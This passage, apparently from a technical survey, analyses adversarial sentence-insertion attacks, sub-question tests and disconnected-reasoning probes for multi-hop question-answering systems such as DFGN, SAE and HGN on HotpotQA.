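A second BERT model takes the question and the chain as input and marks the words that belong to the first hop. It was trained on 700 hand-labelled questions and reached an F1 of 72% on another 200, so the marked words often don't match the first hop exactly.

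The method then replaces the nouns, adjectives and verbs in the chosen hop but keeps names and numbers. It uses an antonym where possible and otherwise a word with a similar GloVe vector, so "was born in" can become "was named in". It creates a false answer in a similar way or takes one of the same kind from another question. Finally, it uses grammar rules to turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement, and inserts that statement at a random position in each of the ten paragraphs.

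The details depend on the type of question:

| Type | Example question | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | When was the singer of the song "Orange" born? | Changes the first hop, from "singer" to "producer", and gives 1950 instead of 1975 |
| Intersection | Which state are Rex Gene Foods and Foodtown both in? | Changes one of the two conditions, chosen at random |
| Comparative | Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf? | Changes the property compared and names the other person |
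| Yes or no | Did Thomas H. Ince and Joseph McGrath have the same nationality? | Changes the property compared and gives the opposite answer |

The main experiment changes the first hop of bridging questions, unlike the Laysan example, which changes the second.

Ding and colleagues checked 100 random examples by hand and reported that the sentences were fluent and did not mislead people, but they gave no human scores. The text as a whole is less natural than its sentences because the same statement about an island appears in ten paragraphs on different subjects. A person would probably notice the repetition and become suspicious.

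### SAE, a graph of sentences

The attack targets the HotpotQA baseline, DFGN and SAE. *Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) built SAE around a graph whose nodes are sentences. SAE's selector compares the ten paragraphs with one another and keeps two. An encoder reads these two with the question, and a small network marks the start and end of the answer directly from the encoder's output.

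SAE's graph connects sentences in the same paragraph. It also connects sentences in different paragraphs if they share a name or noun phrase, or if each contains one from the question. After message passing, SAE uses the sentence nodes to label supporting facts and to decide whether the answer is "yes", "no" or a stretch of text. The graph therefore can't change which stretch of text SAE picks.

As in the other systems, the graph contributes little. With BERT-base, removing message passing lowers joint F1 from 66.45 to 65.53. Replacing the selector with one that scores each paragraph separately lowers it to 59.33. Removing only the edges within paragraphs gives 65.00, slightly worse than removing all message passing.

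Ding and colleagues apparently attacked the larger version, which uses RoBERTa-large as its encoder. The pre-attack answer EM of 67.7 in the 2021 paper matches the score that Tu and colleagues reported for that version. DFGN uses the much smaller BERT-base, so comparing the two models also compares their encoders.

### DFGN falls below the baseline

The scores are answer EM on the HotpotQA development set:

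| System | 2021, original | 2021, attacked | 2023, original | 2023, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline | 42.5 | 29.9 | 42.5 | 29.9 |
| DFGN | 55.9 | 25.6 | 54.2 | 23.6 |
| SAE | 67.7 | 43.0 | 68.1 | 43.0 |

In the 2021 results, DFGN is 13.4 points ahead of the baseline without the attack and 4.3 behind under it. In the 2023 runs, the deficit is 6.3 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Another graph-based system, SAE, also loses about twice as many points as the baseline, but it stays 13.1 ahead.

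When the attack turned a correct answer from DFGN into a wrong one, the model gave the planted answer 59.1% of the time and labelled the planted false sentence as a supporting fact 94.6% of the time. In about 40% of these cases it gave a different wrong answer, so the added text must also cause errors less directly, perhaps by disturbing paragraph selection.

Scores for supporting facts fall even further:

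| System, 2023 runs | Supporting-fact EM | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.5 → 1.4 | 59.2 → 19.9 | 35.6 → 9.8 |
| DFGN | 50.2 → 6.2 | 81.3 → 29.7 | 58.5 → 14.6 |
| SAE | 63.4 → 26.6 | 87.5 → 54.1 | 73.3 → 39.3 |

These figures exaggerate the damage, because a system can make the same mistake once in every paragraph it reads. Suppose a system finds both true supporting sentences but also marks every copy of the false one. If it reads all ten paragraphs, as the baseline does, its precision is 2/12 and its F1 is 0.29. With three paragraphs, roughly DFGN's average, F1 is 0.57, and with SAE's two it is 0.67. The three systems' actual scores fall in the same order, so part of the difference is probably due to how many copies each one reads. Inserting sentences also renumbers the original ones. Ding and colleagues updated the supporting-fact labels to match, and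 any mistake in that step would lower the scores further.

The models found answers much more often than complete evidence. This gap was considered suspicious, but it is weak evidence of a shortcut because selecting one extra sentence reduces a question's supporting-fact EM to zero, even if the model also found and used both true facts.

### Which hop the attack changes hardly matters

Changing different parts of the question gives these answer EM scores:

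| Questions and altered words | Baseline | DFGN | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging, first hop | 26.7 | 16.4 | 47.7 |
| Bridging, second hop | 27.1 | 17.1 | 48.0 |
| Bridging, both hops | 35.4 | 28.5 | 52.9 |
| Intersection, one hop | 28.8 | 26.5 | 48.1 |
| Intersection, both hops | 31.5 | 32.2 | 49.7 |
| All types, relations | 29.9 | 23.6 | 43.0 |
| All types, names | 30.9 | 26.2 | 45.1 |

Ding and colleagues argue that an attack on the first hop does more harm because it misdirects the model's later reasoning. The difference is only 0.3 to 0.7 points, too small to support much of an explanation. Such a small difference is also surprising because, if models relied only on the usual shortcut of matching the second hop, a sentence that kept the second hop intact should fool them far more often than one that changed it. The models seem to respond instead to how much of the whole question a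 sentence repeats, since changing both hops makes the attack clearly weaker. However, the rough division of questions into hops could be hiding a larger difference.

SAE's overall score of 43.0 is lower than its score on either bridging or intersection questions, so it must do much worse on the remaining fifth of the set, the comparative and yes-or-no questions. Working back from the overall scores gives an EM on those questions of about 24% for SAE and over 40% for the other two systems. This is surprising because Tu and colleagues found that, without an attack, SAE did better on comparisons than on bridge questions, with a joint EM of 51.18 against 37.07 for the smaller version. SAE uses its graph to choose between "yes", "no" and a stretch of text, so the graph could be part of the problem. But the planted sentence also directly states the opposite answer, which could mislead the encoder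 regardless of the graph.

### Is the entity graph the weak point?

Ding and colleagues suggest that the attack is especially hard for graph systems to withstand because each false sentence adds nodes and edges to the graph, creating a false path that partly overlaps the true one. They did not attack DFGN with its graph removed, so this remains a hypothesis.

The Laysan example shows how this could happen. DFGN's mask is supposed to start from names in the question, here Hawaii. In the original text, Hawaii is three edges from Laysan: the first leads to Honolulu in the same sentence, the second to the mention of Honolulu in the other paragraph, and the third to Laysan. DFGN's two fusion blocks carry information along only two edges. In the planted sentence, a single edge joins Hawaii to the false island.

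The planted sentence also brings Laysan closer to Hawaii. Xiao and colleagues included edges from title names, so the copy in Laysan's own paragraph puts Hawaii one edge away from Laysan. Both islands are now neighbours of Hawaii, and DFGN's edges have no labels to distinguish northwest from southwest, so only the text vectors contain the word that would rule out the false island.

The evidence suggests that the graph is not the main cause, although this account is plausible. If the errors began with the question's names, replacing those names in the planted sentence should have removed most of them. DFGN's EM rises by only 2.6 points when the attack changes names instead of relations, and remains 28 points below its original score. The baseline, which has no graph, gains 1.0 point from the same change. The graph may account for some of the 1.6-point difference between these gains.

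SAE provides another reason for doubt. It takes its text answers directly from the encoder, yet it scores only about 48% on bridging questions under attack, compared with 68.1% on all questions without an attack. Most of that drop must come from the encoder or the paragraph selector. DFGN differs from the baseline in both, and either could explain why its score drops more.

One way to settle this would be to give DFGN the attacked text with the original graph, then the original text with the attacked graph. In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) ran a similar test on GNN-RAG, which answers questions from the Freebase knowledge base. They reworded questions without changing the answers, for instance by reversing the order of the hops, and EM on one dataset fell from 52.9 to 0.68. When they kept the reworded questions but restored the part of the knowledge base that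 GNN-RAG had selected for the original wording, EM returned to 52.76.

Nearly all of the loss therefore came from selecting and building the graph rather than from the network that reasoned over it. The right answer was still in 74% of the badly chosen graphs, but the network could no longer find it. GNN-RAG differs too much from DFGN for this result to apply there, but the same kind of experiment on DFGN could replace the guesswork.

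### Why AddDoc did less damage to DFGN

In the test by Li and colleagues, AddDoc cost DFGN only a quarter as many EM points as the sentence attack does. Leaving out the comparison questions, which AddDoc doesn't alter, brings DFGN's AddDoc score down to about 44. This can be set beside three results from Ding and colleagues on the same kinds of question:

| Attack on DFGN, bridging and intersection questions | Added text | Answer EM |
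|---|---|---|
| AddDoc, Li and colleagues | False paragraphs | About 44 |
| AddDoc, Ding and colleagues | False paragraphs | 38.9 |
| AddSent | One sentence with most content words changed | 20.1 |
| Reasoning-chain attack | One sentence with one hop changed | 17.7 |

Both teams ran AddDoc, and their results differ by about five points. They may have used different test sets from the four by Jiang and Bansal, and their training runs also differed.

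The gap between AddDoc and the reasoning-chain attack is much larger in Ding and colleagues' own results, where DFGN scores 21 points lower under the reasoning-chain attack. Most of that drop already occurs under AddSent, which Robin Jia and Percy Liang designed in 2017 for single-passage questions. AddSent replaces the question's names and does not target a hop, but it still brings DFGN down to 20.1. Targeting one hop lowers the score by only another 2.4 points. Most of the extra damage therefore seems to come from adding a sentence that closely resembles the question, whichever hop it changes.

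Such a sentence is more harmful than a false paragraph, probably for two reasons. First, DFGN's selector can discard a whole paragraph, but it can't discard a single sentence from a paragraph it needs. Second, the false sentence repeats most of the question in one place, while the true evidence is split between two paragraphs, so the false sentence can match the question better than any true one. AddDoc's false paragraph, by contrast, imitates only the paragraph with the answer.

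SAE's results show that robustness to one attack is a poor guide to robustness to another. Under AddDoc, SAE lost 19.1 points of F1 and DFGN lost about 8, though different teams ran these two tests. Under the reasoning-chain attack, SAE lost 27.3 points and DFGN lost 36.8.

### Retraining on attacked questions

Ding and colleagues also created attacked versions of 20% of the training questions, added them to the original training set and trained each system again from scratch:

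| System after retraining | Answer EM, original | Answer EM, attacked | Supporting-fact EM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.2 | 41.9 | 6.5 |
| DFGN | 54.9 | 40.1 | 13.0 |
| SAE | 65.9 | 53.0 | 42.8 |

Retraining raises answer EM under attack by 12.0 points for the baseline, 16.5 for DFGN and 10.0 for SAE. The paper's text gives gains of 13.3 and 31.3 for the first two, but those figures use the retrained models' scores on the original questions. DFGN still scores slightly below the baseline. Retraining also lowers SAE's score on the original questions by 2.2 points.

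The retrained DFGN also scores higher under the other attacks, gaining 15.2 points under AddSent but only 4.1 under AddDoc. It seems to have learned mainly to give less weight to sentences that look like the question. Better multi-hop reasoning should have produced a larger gain under AddDoc.

When trained only on attacked questions, the baseline reaches 49.0 under attack, higher than the 43.2 it achieves on the original questions after mixed training. The false sentences must be helping it. For comparative and yes-or-no questions, the planted answer is always the wrong one of two options, so a model that recognises the planted sentence can choose the other option. Some of the improvement after ordinary retraining may come from the same shortcut.

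### Other tests of HGN, KGNN and CogQA

No published attack appears to insert false sentences into the text that HGN, KGNN or CogQA reads. HGN's hyperlinks may have protected it from AddDoc's false paragraphs, but they would protect it less from a false sentence inside a correctly chosen paragraph.

Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, tested HGN by changing the question instead of the text. They reversed 549 date-comparison questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, for example from "born first" to "born later", so that the right answer became the other person.

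HGN's EM was 66.85 on the original questions and 71.95 on the reversed ones. If changing the word had never changed HGN's answer, it could have been right only once per pair, and the two scores could have totaled at most 100. They total 138.8, so HGN answered both versions correctly in at least 38.8% of pairs. Its answers evidently depended on the relation in many cases. But these questions name both possible answers and have no hidden bridge entity, so the test doesn't show how HGN would handle the question about Laysan.

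Yun and colleagues also use false chains to target individual hops in a test of language models. Qwen2.5-7B's EM fell from 22.80 on two-hop questions to 12.84 on four-hop questions. Questions with more hops also come with more false chains, so the extra hops may not be the only cause.

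## Whether the models can answer the sub-questions

A system that finds the bridge entity on its way to an answer should be able to name that entity when asked. Tang and colleagues tested this by asking DFGN and CogQA about each hop separately. Of the full questions each model had answered correctly, DFGN failed at least one of the two hops in 60% and CogQA in 50%. Both rates are lower with more lenient scoring, and shortcuts can explain only some of the failures.

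### One thousand questions split in two

One HotpotQA question asks when Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The first sub-question is which film that is (*End of Days*), and the second is what year the band performed a promo for *End of Days* (1999, which also answers the whole question). In the published example, a system correctly answers the whole question and the second sub-question, but it answers the first with *True Lies*, a Schwarzenegger film described in one of the irrelevant paragraphs.

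Tang and colleagues made such pairs from bridge questions in the development set, using the distractor setting:

1. A model trained on 400 annotated questions predicts where to cut the question, and hand-written rules turn the pieces into two sub-questions.
2. A program finds the bridge entity, which becomes the answer to the first sub-question. It matches paragraph titles much as Jiang and Bansal did, with extra rules for unclear cases.
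3. An annotator discards questions that have a wrong answer or don't need two hops, then checks the sub-questions and answers and corrects them where necessary.

Tang and colleagues published the resulting 1,000 examples in April 2021, with scores for three systems. The third, DecompRC, has no graph and splits questions into parts itself. A model from DecompRC also split the test questions, which may give DecompRC an advantage. CogQA normally fetches its own articles, and the paper doesn't explain how CogQA received the ten paragraphs.

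| System (EM / F1) | Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 58.1 / 72.0 | 54.6 / 68.5 | 49.3 / 60.8 |
| CogQA | 53.2 / 67.8 | 58.6 / 69.7 | 54.0 / 68.5 |
| DecompRC | 63.1 / 77.6 | 61.0 / 75.2 | 56.8 / 70.8 |

DFGN does worst on the second sub-question, which ought to be easier than the whole question because it names the bridge entity.

### Correct answers with a failed part

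These averages don't show whether a system fails the parts of the same questions it answers correctly. For that, Tang and colleagues sorted the examples into eight outcomes, here as percentages of the 1,000 under exact match:

| Whole | First part | Second part | DFGN | CogQA | DecompRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 23.0 | 26.7 | 31.3 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 9.7 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
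| Right | Wrong | Right | 17.9 | 17.8 | 19.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7.5 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 17.0 | 22.5 | 18.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3.5 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16.5 | 14.8 | 11.9 |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly (23.0 + 9.7 + 17.9 + 7.5). In 35.1% of all examples (9.7 + 17.9 + 7.5), it answered the whole question correctly but failed at least one sub-question. These examples make up 60.4% of its correct answers (35.1/58.1). The same calculation gives 49.8% for CogQA and 50.4% for DecompRC.

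Exact match inflates these failure rates by rejecting answers such as "City of Angles" when the reference answer is "City of Angles (film)". Tang and colleagues therefore added a partial match, which accepts an answer if its F1 is above 0.8, or above 0.6 when one of the two strings contains the other. Under partial match, the failure rates drop to 48.9% for DFGN, 38.9% for CogQA and 38.4% for DecompRC. Even this rule may be too strict, because read literally it rejects "the company Mondelez International" for "Mondelez International, Inc.", which the paper gives as an example of a partial match.

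Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-based Conservation Learning for Multi-hop Question Answering*, ran the same 1,000 examples on HGN and on PCL, their own graph-free reader. The next table breaks down the failures of all five systems, as percentages of the whole questions each answered correctly under exact match:

| System | Any part failed | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
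| DFGN | 60.4 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 12.9 |
| CogQA | 49.8 | 33.5 | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| DecompRC | 50.4 | 30.3 | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| HGN | 41.9 | 28.8 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| PCL | 40.9 | 28.9 | 9.2 | 2.8 |

A system that used a shortcut would fail only the first sub-question. Tang and colleagues noticed that in many failures, the words around the answer closely resemble the second sub-question. A system could find 1999 by looking for "Guns N' Roses" without identifying the film. The share of cases where a system fails only the first sub-question is about 30% for every system, with or without a graph, so it may depend more on the questions than on how the systems work. Under partial match, the share is 22% to 25% for the three systems Tang and colleagues tested.

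Failures on the second sub-question need another explanation, because "Guns N' Roses" appears there too, and a system that matched those words once should be able to match them again. These cases make up about half of DFGN's failures and a third of CogQA's and HGN's. They suggest that the systems are sensitive to how a question is worded, whether or not they took a shortcut.

### Shortcuts or unfamiliar questions?

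HotpotQA's training questions are mostly long, so short ones may cause trouble simply because they look different. But CogQA does slightly better on average on the sub-questions than on the whole questions, which suggests that this is not the full explanation. Tang and colleagues reported no control, such as a system trained on single-hop questions, but two later studies come close to providing one.

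PCL's developers train it first on SQuAD's single-passage questions, then freeze the encoder and train additional layers on HotpotQA, so that the system keeps what it learned from SQuAD. If unfamiliarity with single-passage questions were the main problem, PCL should fail far fewer sub-questions than HGN, but their failure rates are only one point apart. PCL's F1 is on average 4.8 points lower on the sub-questions than on the whole questions, compared with 4.3 for HGN. (Deng and colleagues give PCL's average drop as 2.4, which doesn't match their table.) The comparison is imperfect because PCL's added layers train only on HotpotQA, and because HGN's exact-match scores differ by two to three points between two tables in the paper.

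Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, provide a better control by fine-tuning two models on both whole questions and their single-hop parts, using another dataset, ComplexWebQuestions. UnifiedQA answers from memory, while RAG receives passages containing the answers. Among the bridge-entity questions each model answered correctly, UnifiedQA still got a part wrong in about 27% and RAG in about 25%. One model correctly named CenturyLink Field, home of the Seattle Seahawks, as the stadium of the 2006 NFC championship winners, but named the Indianapolis Colts as the winners. Training on short questions evidently doesn't remove the problem, though the datasets are too different to show how much it would have lowered DFGN's rate.

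The table of outcomes can also be read in the other direction, to see how often a system answers the whole question when it gets a given part right or wrong. Under partial match, the rates are:

| Whole question right when | DFGN | CogQA | DecompRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part right | 75% | 70% | 79% |
| First part wrong | 65% | 60% | 73% |
| Second part right | 88% | 85% | 92% |
| Second part wrong | 46% | 29% | 42% |

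DFGN and CogQA score only about ten points lower on the whole question when they fail to name the bridge entity. Failing the second sub-question is bound to matter more, since it has the same answer as the whole question. But if the systems needed the first hop, and the first sub-question measured it well, failing the first sub-question should lower their scores much more than it does.

Asking the sub-questions separately may not measure the first hop well, because the whole question contains more clues. "Guns N' Roses" helps to identify *End of Days* among Schwarzenegger's films, but the first sub-question leaves the band out. A system could therefore find the right film while answering the whole question and still name *True Lies* when asked about the film alone. CogQA's saved graph would show whether it had visited the bridge entity's article, but Tang and colleagues don't report checking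 it. Answering a sub-question correctly also doesn't prove that the system used that answer in the whole question, since it can name the film when asked and still reach the final answer, 1999, by matching keywords. Tests for disconnected reasoning avoid these problems by separating the two facts instead of splitting the question.

### Language models that fail a part

Language models also give correct answers to questions whose parts they fail. In *MoreHopQA*, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 150 two-hop questions, some from Tang and colleagues' set, and supplied only the relevant paragraphs. GPT-4 answered 88.7% correctly, but in about a third of those cases it failed at least one sub-question. Schnitzler and colleagues concluded that it relies heavily on shortcuts, but the scores suggest that much of the problem is the wording of its answers. Its F1 was 11 points higher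 than its EM on the first sub-question (84.0 against 72.7) but under 4 points higher on the whole question, so many of the "failed" first hops must have been at least partly right.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), who are not the developers of S2G, used the same kind of outcome table in *CofCA* for questions about rewritten Wikipedia passages, whose invented facts a model can't have memorised. GPT-4 had a correct reasoning chain for only 36.3% of the whole dataset. This figure can't be compared with the failure rates above, because the dataset includes chains of up to four hops and each extra hop is another chance to fail.

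*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* comes closest to repeating the original test, using Tang and colleagues' questions with Gemma-3-27B. In English, Gemma failed at least one sub-question for about 12% of the questions it answered correctly. This is far below DFGN's 60%, but the test was easier. Gemma received only the two relevant documents, and the researchers had removed any question that the tested models could answer from just one of them. That should have removed most shortcuts, but Gemma still failed only the first sub-question for 7% of the questions it answered correctly.

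For Chinese questions with documents in other languages, that figure rose to 33%. Some of these may be correct names in the wrong language. When answering whole questions, Gemma made this error more often if the languages were mixed.

In the same experiment, Gemma evidently used the first document even when it failed the first sub-question. The researchers removed words from the documents and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect, and its share was usually larger when Gemma had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly. This doesn't prove that Gemma had identified the bridge entity.

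### Right parts, wrong whole

Recent work has paid more attention to the opposite failure, in which a model answers every part correctly but gets the whole question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of such examples. Press and colleagues first documented the gap in GPT-3 in 2022, and the 2025 paper confirms that newer models such as Llama 3 have one too. By that definition, the gap on the 1,000 examples is 4.9% for DFGN and 2.8% for HGN, so the graph systems rarely failed this way.

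Combining the answers to sub-questions seems to be a larger problem for language models on harder tasks. For *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-hop questions, each with at least one step of arithmetic or other quantitative reasoning, and gave the models four options but no documents. One question asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-person committees that a group of seven can form. The models tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a model had answered all four parts correctly, it still got the whole question right only about 60% of the time on average if it had to answer directly. Letting models write out their reasoning raised this by 21.9 points, so much of the gap came from having to answer without working through the steps.

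Written reasoning doesn't always close the compositionality gap. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tests models on problems that combine one common-sense step with one math step. Models solved 51% of the combined problems on average, with a gap of 29%, and the gap was as large for models trained to reason as for the others. Non-experts solved the combined problems about as often as they solved both steps separately.

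Prompts that led Gemma through the sub-questions raised its average F1 across the five languages from 7 to 40 on questions where it had answered both sub-questions correctly but not the full question. Any second attempt might have raised the score, since these questions were chosen because the first attempt had failed, but asking Gemma to think step by step helped much less. The sub-questions came from the dataset, so this doesn't show that Gemma could have split the questions itself.

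Grading errors affect this kind of test too. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) initially found a composition gap in 33% to 48% of families of mathematics problems, depending on the model. After a review by GPT-5.5 removed cases such as correct answers in an unexpected format, the gap remained in 24% to 37% of families. The researchers then gave Qwen3-8B a plan and every intermediate answer for 18 families that they had confirmed as real failures. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. In one family, it solved both intermediate problems every time on their own, but failed the whole problem in all eight attempts even when given both answers.

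## How much can be answered without connecting the two facts

A model that reads each paragraph separately can't use one to interpret another. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built such a model from BERT. It reached an answer F1 of 67.08 on HotpotQA's development set in the distractor setting. DFGN, which uses an entity graph, scored 69.23 on the same questions.

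### One paragraph at a time

The single-paragraph reader takes the question and one paragraph as input. It produces a possible answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. After doing this for all ten paragraphs, it returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve protects. The intended first hop is to identify the animal as the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it gives the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", so the reader can answer without the paragraph about the reserve.

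Min and colleagues looked through 100 bridge questions by hand, along with their paragraphs, to see why this works so often:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both hops | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | The industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures |
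| Single-hop question | 8% | The release date of an album by Poison |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% | |

The Hefferline question needs both hops because the irrelevant paragraphs mention other universities. The Corliss Archer question can be answered without finding out who played her, because only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position. This shortcut would disappear in the fullwiki setting, where many actresses would fit. The Kaiser question can be answered in one hop in any setting, because the company had only one founder and the description of him is unnecessary.

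The 27% figure has a margin of error of about nine points and covers only bridge questions. The researchers used automatic rules to class 45% of comparison questions as multi-hop and another 36% as possibly multi-hop, depending on the text. Combining the two types gives a rough estimate that 30% to 40% of the whole development set is multi-hop.

People can skip the first hop too. Graduate students given all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.37 on 200 bridge questions. Another group, who didn't get the paragraph for the first hop, scored 82.06. The second score is higher than the hand analysis would suggest, perhaps because people can guess between two or three plausible answers.

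Harder irrelevant paragraphs hurt the reader less once it had been trained on them. Min and colleagues chose, from 50 candidates, the eight paragraphs that the reader scored as most likely to contain the answer, and its F1 fell to 46.84. After retraining on paragraphs chosen the same way, its F1 rose to 60.10, although it still couldn't connect two paragraphs. Recovery after adversarial training, which several systems in earlier sections showed, is therefore poor evidence that a system has learned multi-hop reasoning.

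Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence separately. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. This figure isn't comparable with F1, because finding the sentence is easier than extracting the answer. On WikiHop, the multiple-choice dataset used to test earlier graph readers, a model that saw only the question and the options reached 59.7% accuracy. MHQA-GRN, which reads the documents and builds a graph over them, scored only three points higher.

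Some of these solutions may be specific to readers trained on HotpotQA. In Malon and Bai (2020), *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*, a BERT reader trained only on SQuAD 2.0 scored 34.9 F1 on bridge questions, even though it was given the paragraph containing the answer and no others. SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions, so the reader may have declined to answer some questions whose answers it could have guessed.

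### The condition for disconnected reasoning

A single-paragraph reader shows that shortcuts exist, but other systems may not use them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a probe that can test any reader for disconnected reasoning. A model reasons this way when it answers correctly by combining what it finds in separate parts of the evidence, without using one part to select the other.

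Let $C$ be the text supplied with question $Q$, $F$ the set of facts needed to answer it, and $A$ the correct answer. Split $F$ into two non-empty parts, $F_1$ and $F_2$, that have nothing in common. Run the model $M$ twice, each time with one part missing, and record its answer $a$ and confidence $s$:

$$(a_1,s_1)=M(Q,\,C\setminus F_2),\qquad (a_2,s_2)=M(Q,\,C\setminus F_1)$$

The model meets the condition if its higher-confidence answer is $A$ for at least one such split. For supporting facts, the two sets that the model returns must combine to equal $F$. There are $2^{n-1}-1$ possible splits of $n$ facts, so two facts have only one. On HotpotQA, Trivedi and colleagues treated each of the two relevant paragraphs as one fact because they found the sentence labels too noisy.

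A model gets no credit for disconnected reasoning on a question that it answers wrongly with the full text. Each question therefore counts for the lower of its ordinary score and its probe score:

$$\text{disconnected score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\min\left(\text{F1}_{\text{full}}(q),\ \text{F1}_{\text{probe}}(q)\right)$$

The rest of the ordinary score is the part that the probe attributes to connected reasoning. Here is an example with three questions and invented results, with confidence in brackets:

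| Question | Full text | First-hop paragraph removed | Answer paragraph removed | Probe result | Disconnected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmeichel's award | Right | Right (0.9) | Wrong (0.3) | Right | 1 |
| Hefferline's city | Right | Wrong (0.6) | Wrong (0.4) | Wrong | 0 |
| Corliss Archer | Wrong | Right (0.7) | Wrong (0.2) | Right | 0 |

The model answers two of the three questions correctly, for a score of 66.7. The disconnected score is 33.3, from the Schmeichel question. The other 33.3 comes from the Hefferline question, which the model can answer only when it has both paragraphs.

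### Most of XLNet's score survives

Trivedi and colleagues probed their own version of the HotpotQA baseline, which had an answer F1 of 60.2, and XLNet-Base, a pre-trained language model that can process all ten paragraphs as one sequence, which had 71.9. Only 17.5 of XLNet's points depended on having both supporting paragraphs together, so it could get about three quarters of its score without combining them.

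The baseline scored about as many points through connected reasoning as XLNet did, so nearly all of XLNet's lead of almost 12 points came from disconnected reasoning. On a stricter measure that also required the right supporting paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points, three of which came from connected reasoning.

A model trained with both paragraphs might be confused when one is missing. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 1% or 5% of the probe's training data, and the results barely changed. As another check, they trained an XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. It scored 67.4 and kept nearly all of that score on the probe, as expected for a model that can't connect paragraphs.

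That second check also gives another estimate of how much connecting paragraphs adds to the score. The ordinary XLNet beats the single-paragraph version by only 4.5 points, far fewer than the 17.5 classified as connected in the probe. The ordinary model seems to use both paragraphs for some questions that a specialised single-paragraph model can answer from one.

A correct answer in the probe doesn't prove that the model ignored the first fact when it was there. A model that reads carefully might use the fact when it is present and make a good guess when it is missing, especially on a yes-or-no question. The model may also remember the missing fact from pre-training, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. The disconnected score is best read as how well a model can do without connecting the facts.

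### Contexts with a missing fact

Trivedi and colleagues then altered HotpotQA so that a good guess would not be enough. Each question comes with three versions of its text. One lacks the first relevant paragraph, one lacks the second, and one has both but lacks an irrelevant paragraph, so all three are the same length. The model must say whether each version contains enough information, and its answer to the version with both relevant paragraphs counts only if it judges all three correctly.

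For the Schmeichel question, a keyword matcher finds the award whether or not the text says who Kasper's father is, so it has no basis for labeling the text insufficient when that fact is missing. A model that looks for the link between the two facts should detect that it is missing.

XLNet was trained specifically for the probe to measure how well disconnected reasoning could do on each version of the dataset. It reached an answer F1 of 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the altered ones. The single-paragraph XLNet fell from 67.4 to 44.1.

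Two controls suggest the new test is harder for the intended reason. People checked 115 questions and found only two in which an irrelevant paragraph could replace the missing fact. When the researchers required correct answers to three complete versions of each text, scores hardly fell, so the stricter grading alone doesn't explain the drop.

The altered dataset still allows a lot of disconnected reasoning. The single-paragraph model labels a text sufficient if it finds at least two relevant paragraphs, and it can identify each of them by its wording. Even so, the alteration reduced disconnected reasoning more than adding false paragraphs with AddDoc did. On answers and supporting sentences together, XLNet's score from disconnected reasoning was 47 with AddDoc, 36 with the alteration and 33 with both.

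### What this means for the graph systems

A high HotpotQA score is weak evidence of multi-step reasoning for any architecture, including a graph network. DFGN scores only about two points higher than the single-paragraph BERT. HGN's F1 of 82.2 is about five points higher than that of the RoBERTa-large reader from an earlier section, which also processes paragraphs separately.

These gaps don't show how the graph systems reach their answers, because one system can use both facts on a question that another solves with one. Trivedi and colleagues list DFGN's score only for comparison, and no published study appears to have run their probe on DFGN, CogQA, KGNN or HGN. DFGN, KGNN and HGN would be easy to test because the probe only removes paragraphs from the input. For CogQA, the tester would also have to stop the system from fetching the missing article.

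In the fullwiki setting, CogQA scored 48.87 on the test set, while the single-paragraph BERT scored 38.40 on the development set. Much of the difference could come from finding the right articles. When Min and colleagues gave their reader 500 retrieved paragraphs, it scored 39.12, and adding the two relevant ones raised its score to 53.12.

### 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue

Two later datasets were designed to make the first hop necessary. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultihopQA from Wikidata triples and hand-written templates. For example, two "father" triples produce a question about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. For bridge questions, the first article must mention the bridge entity but not the answer, and the second must mention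 the answer but not the starting entity.

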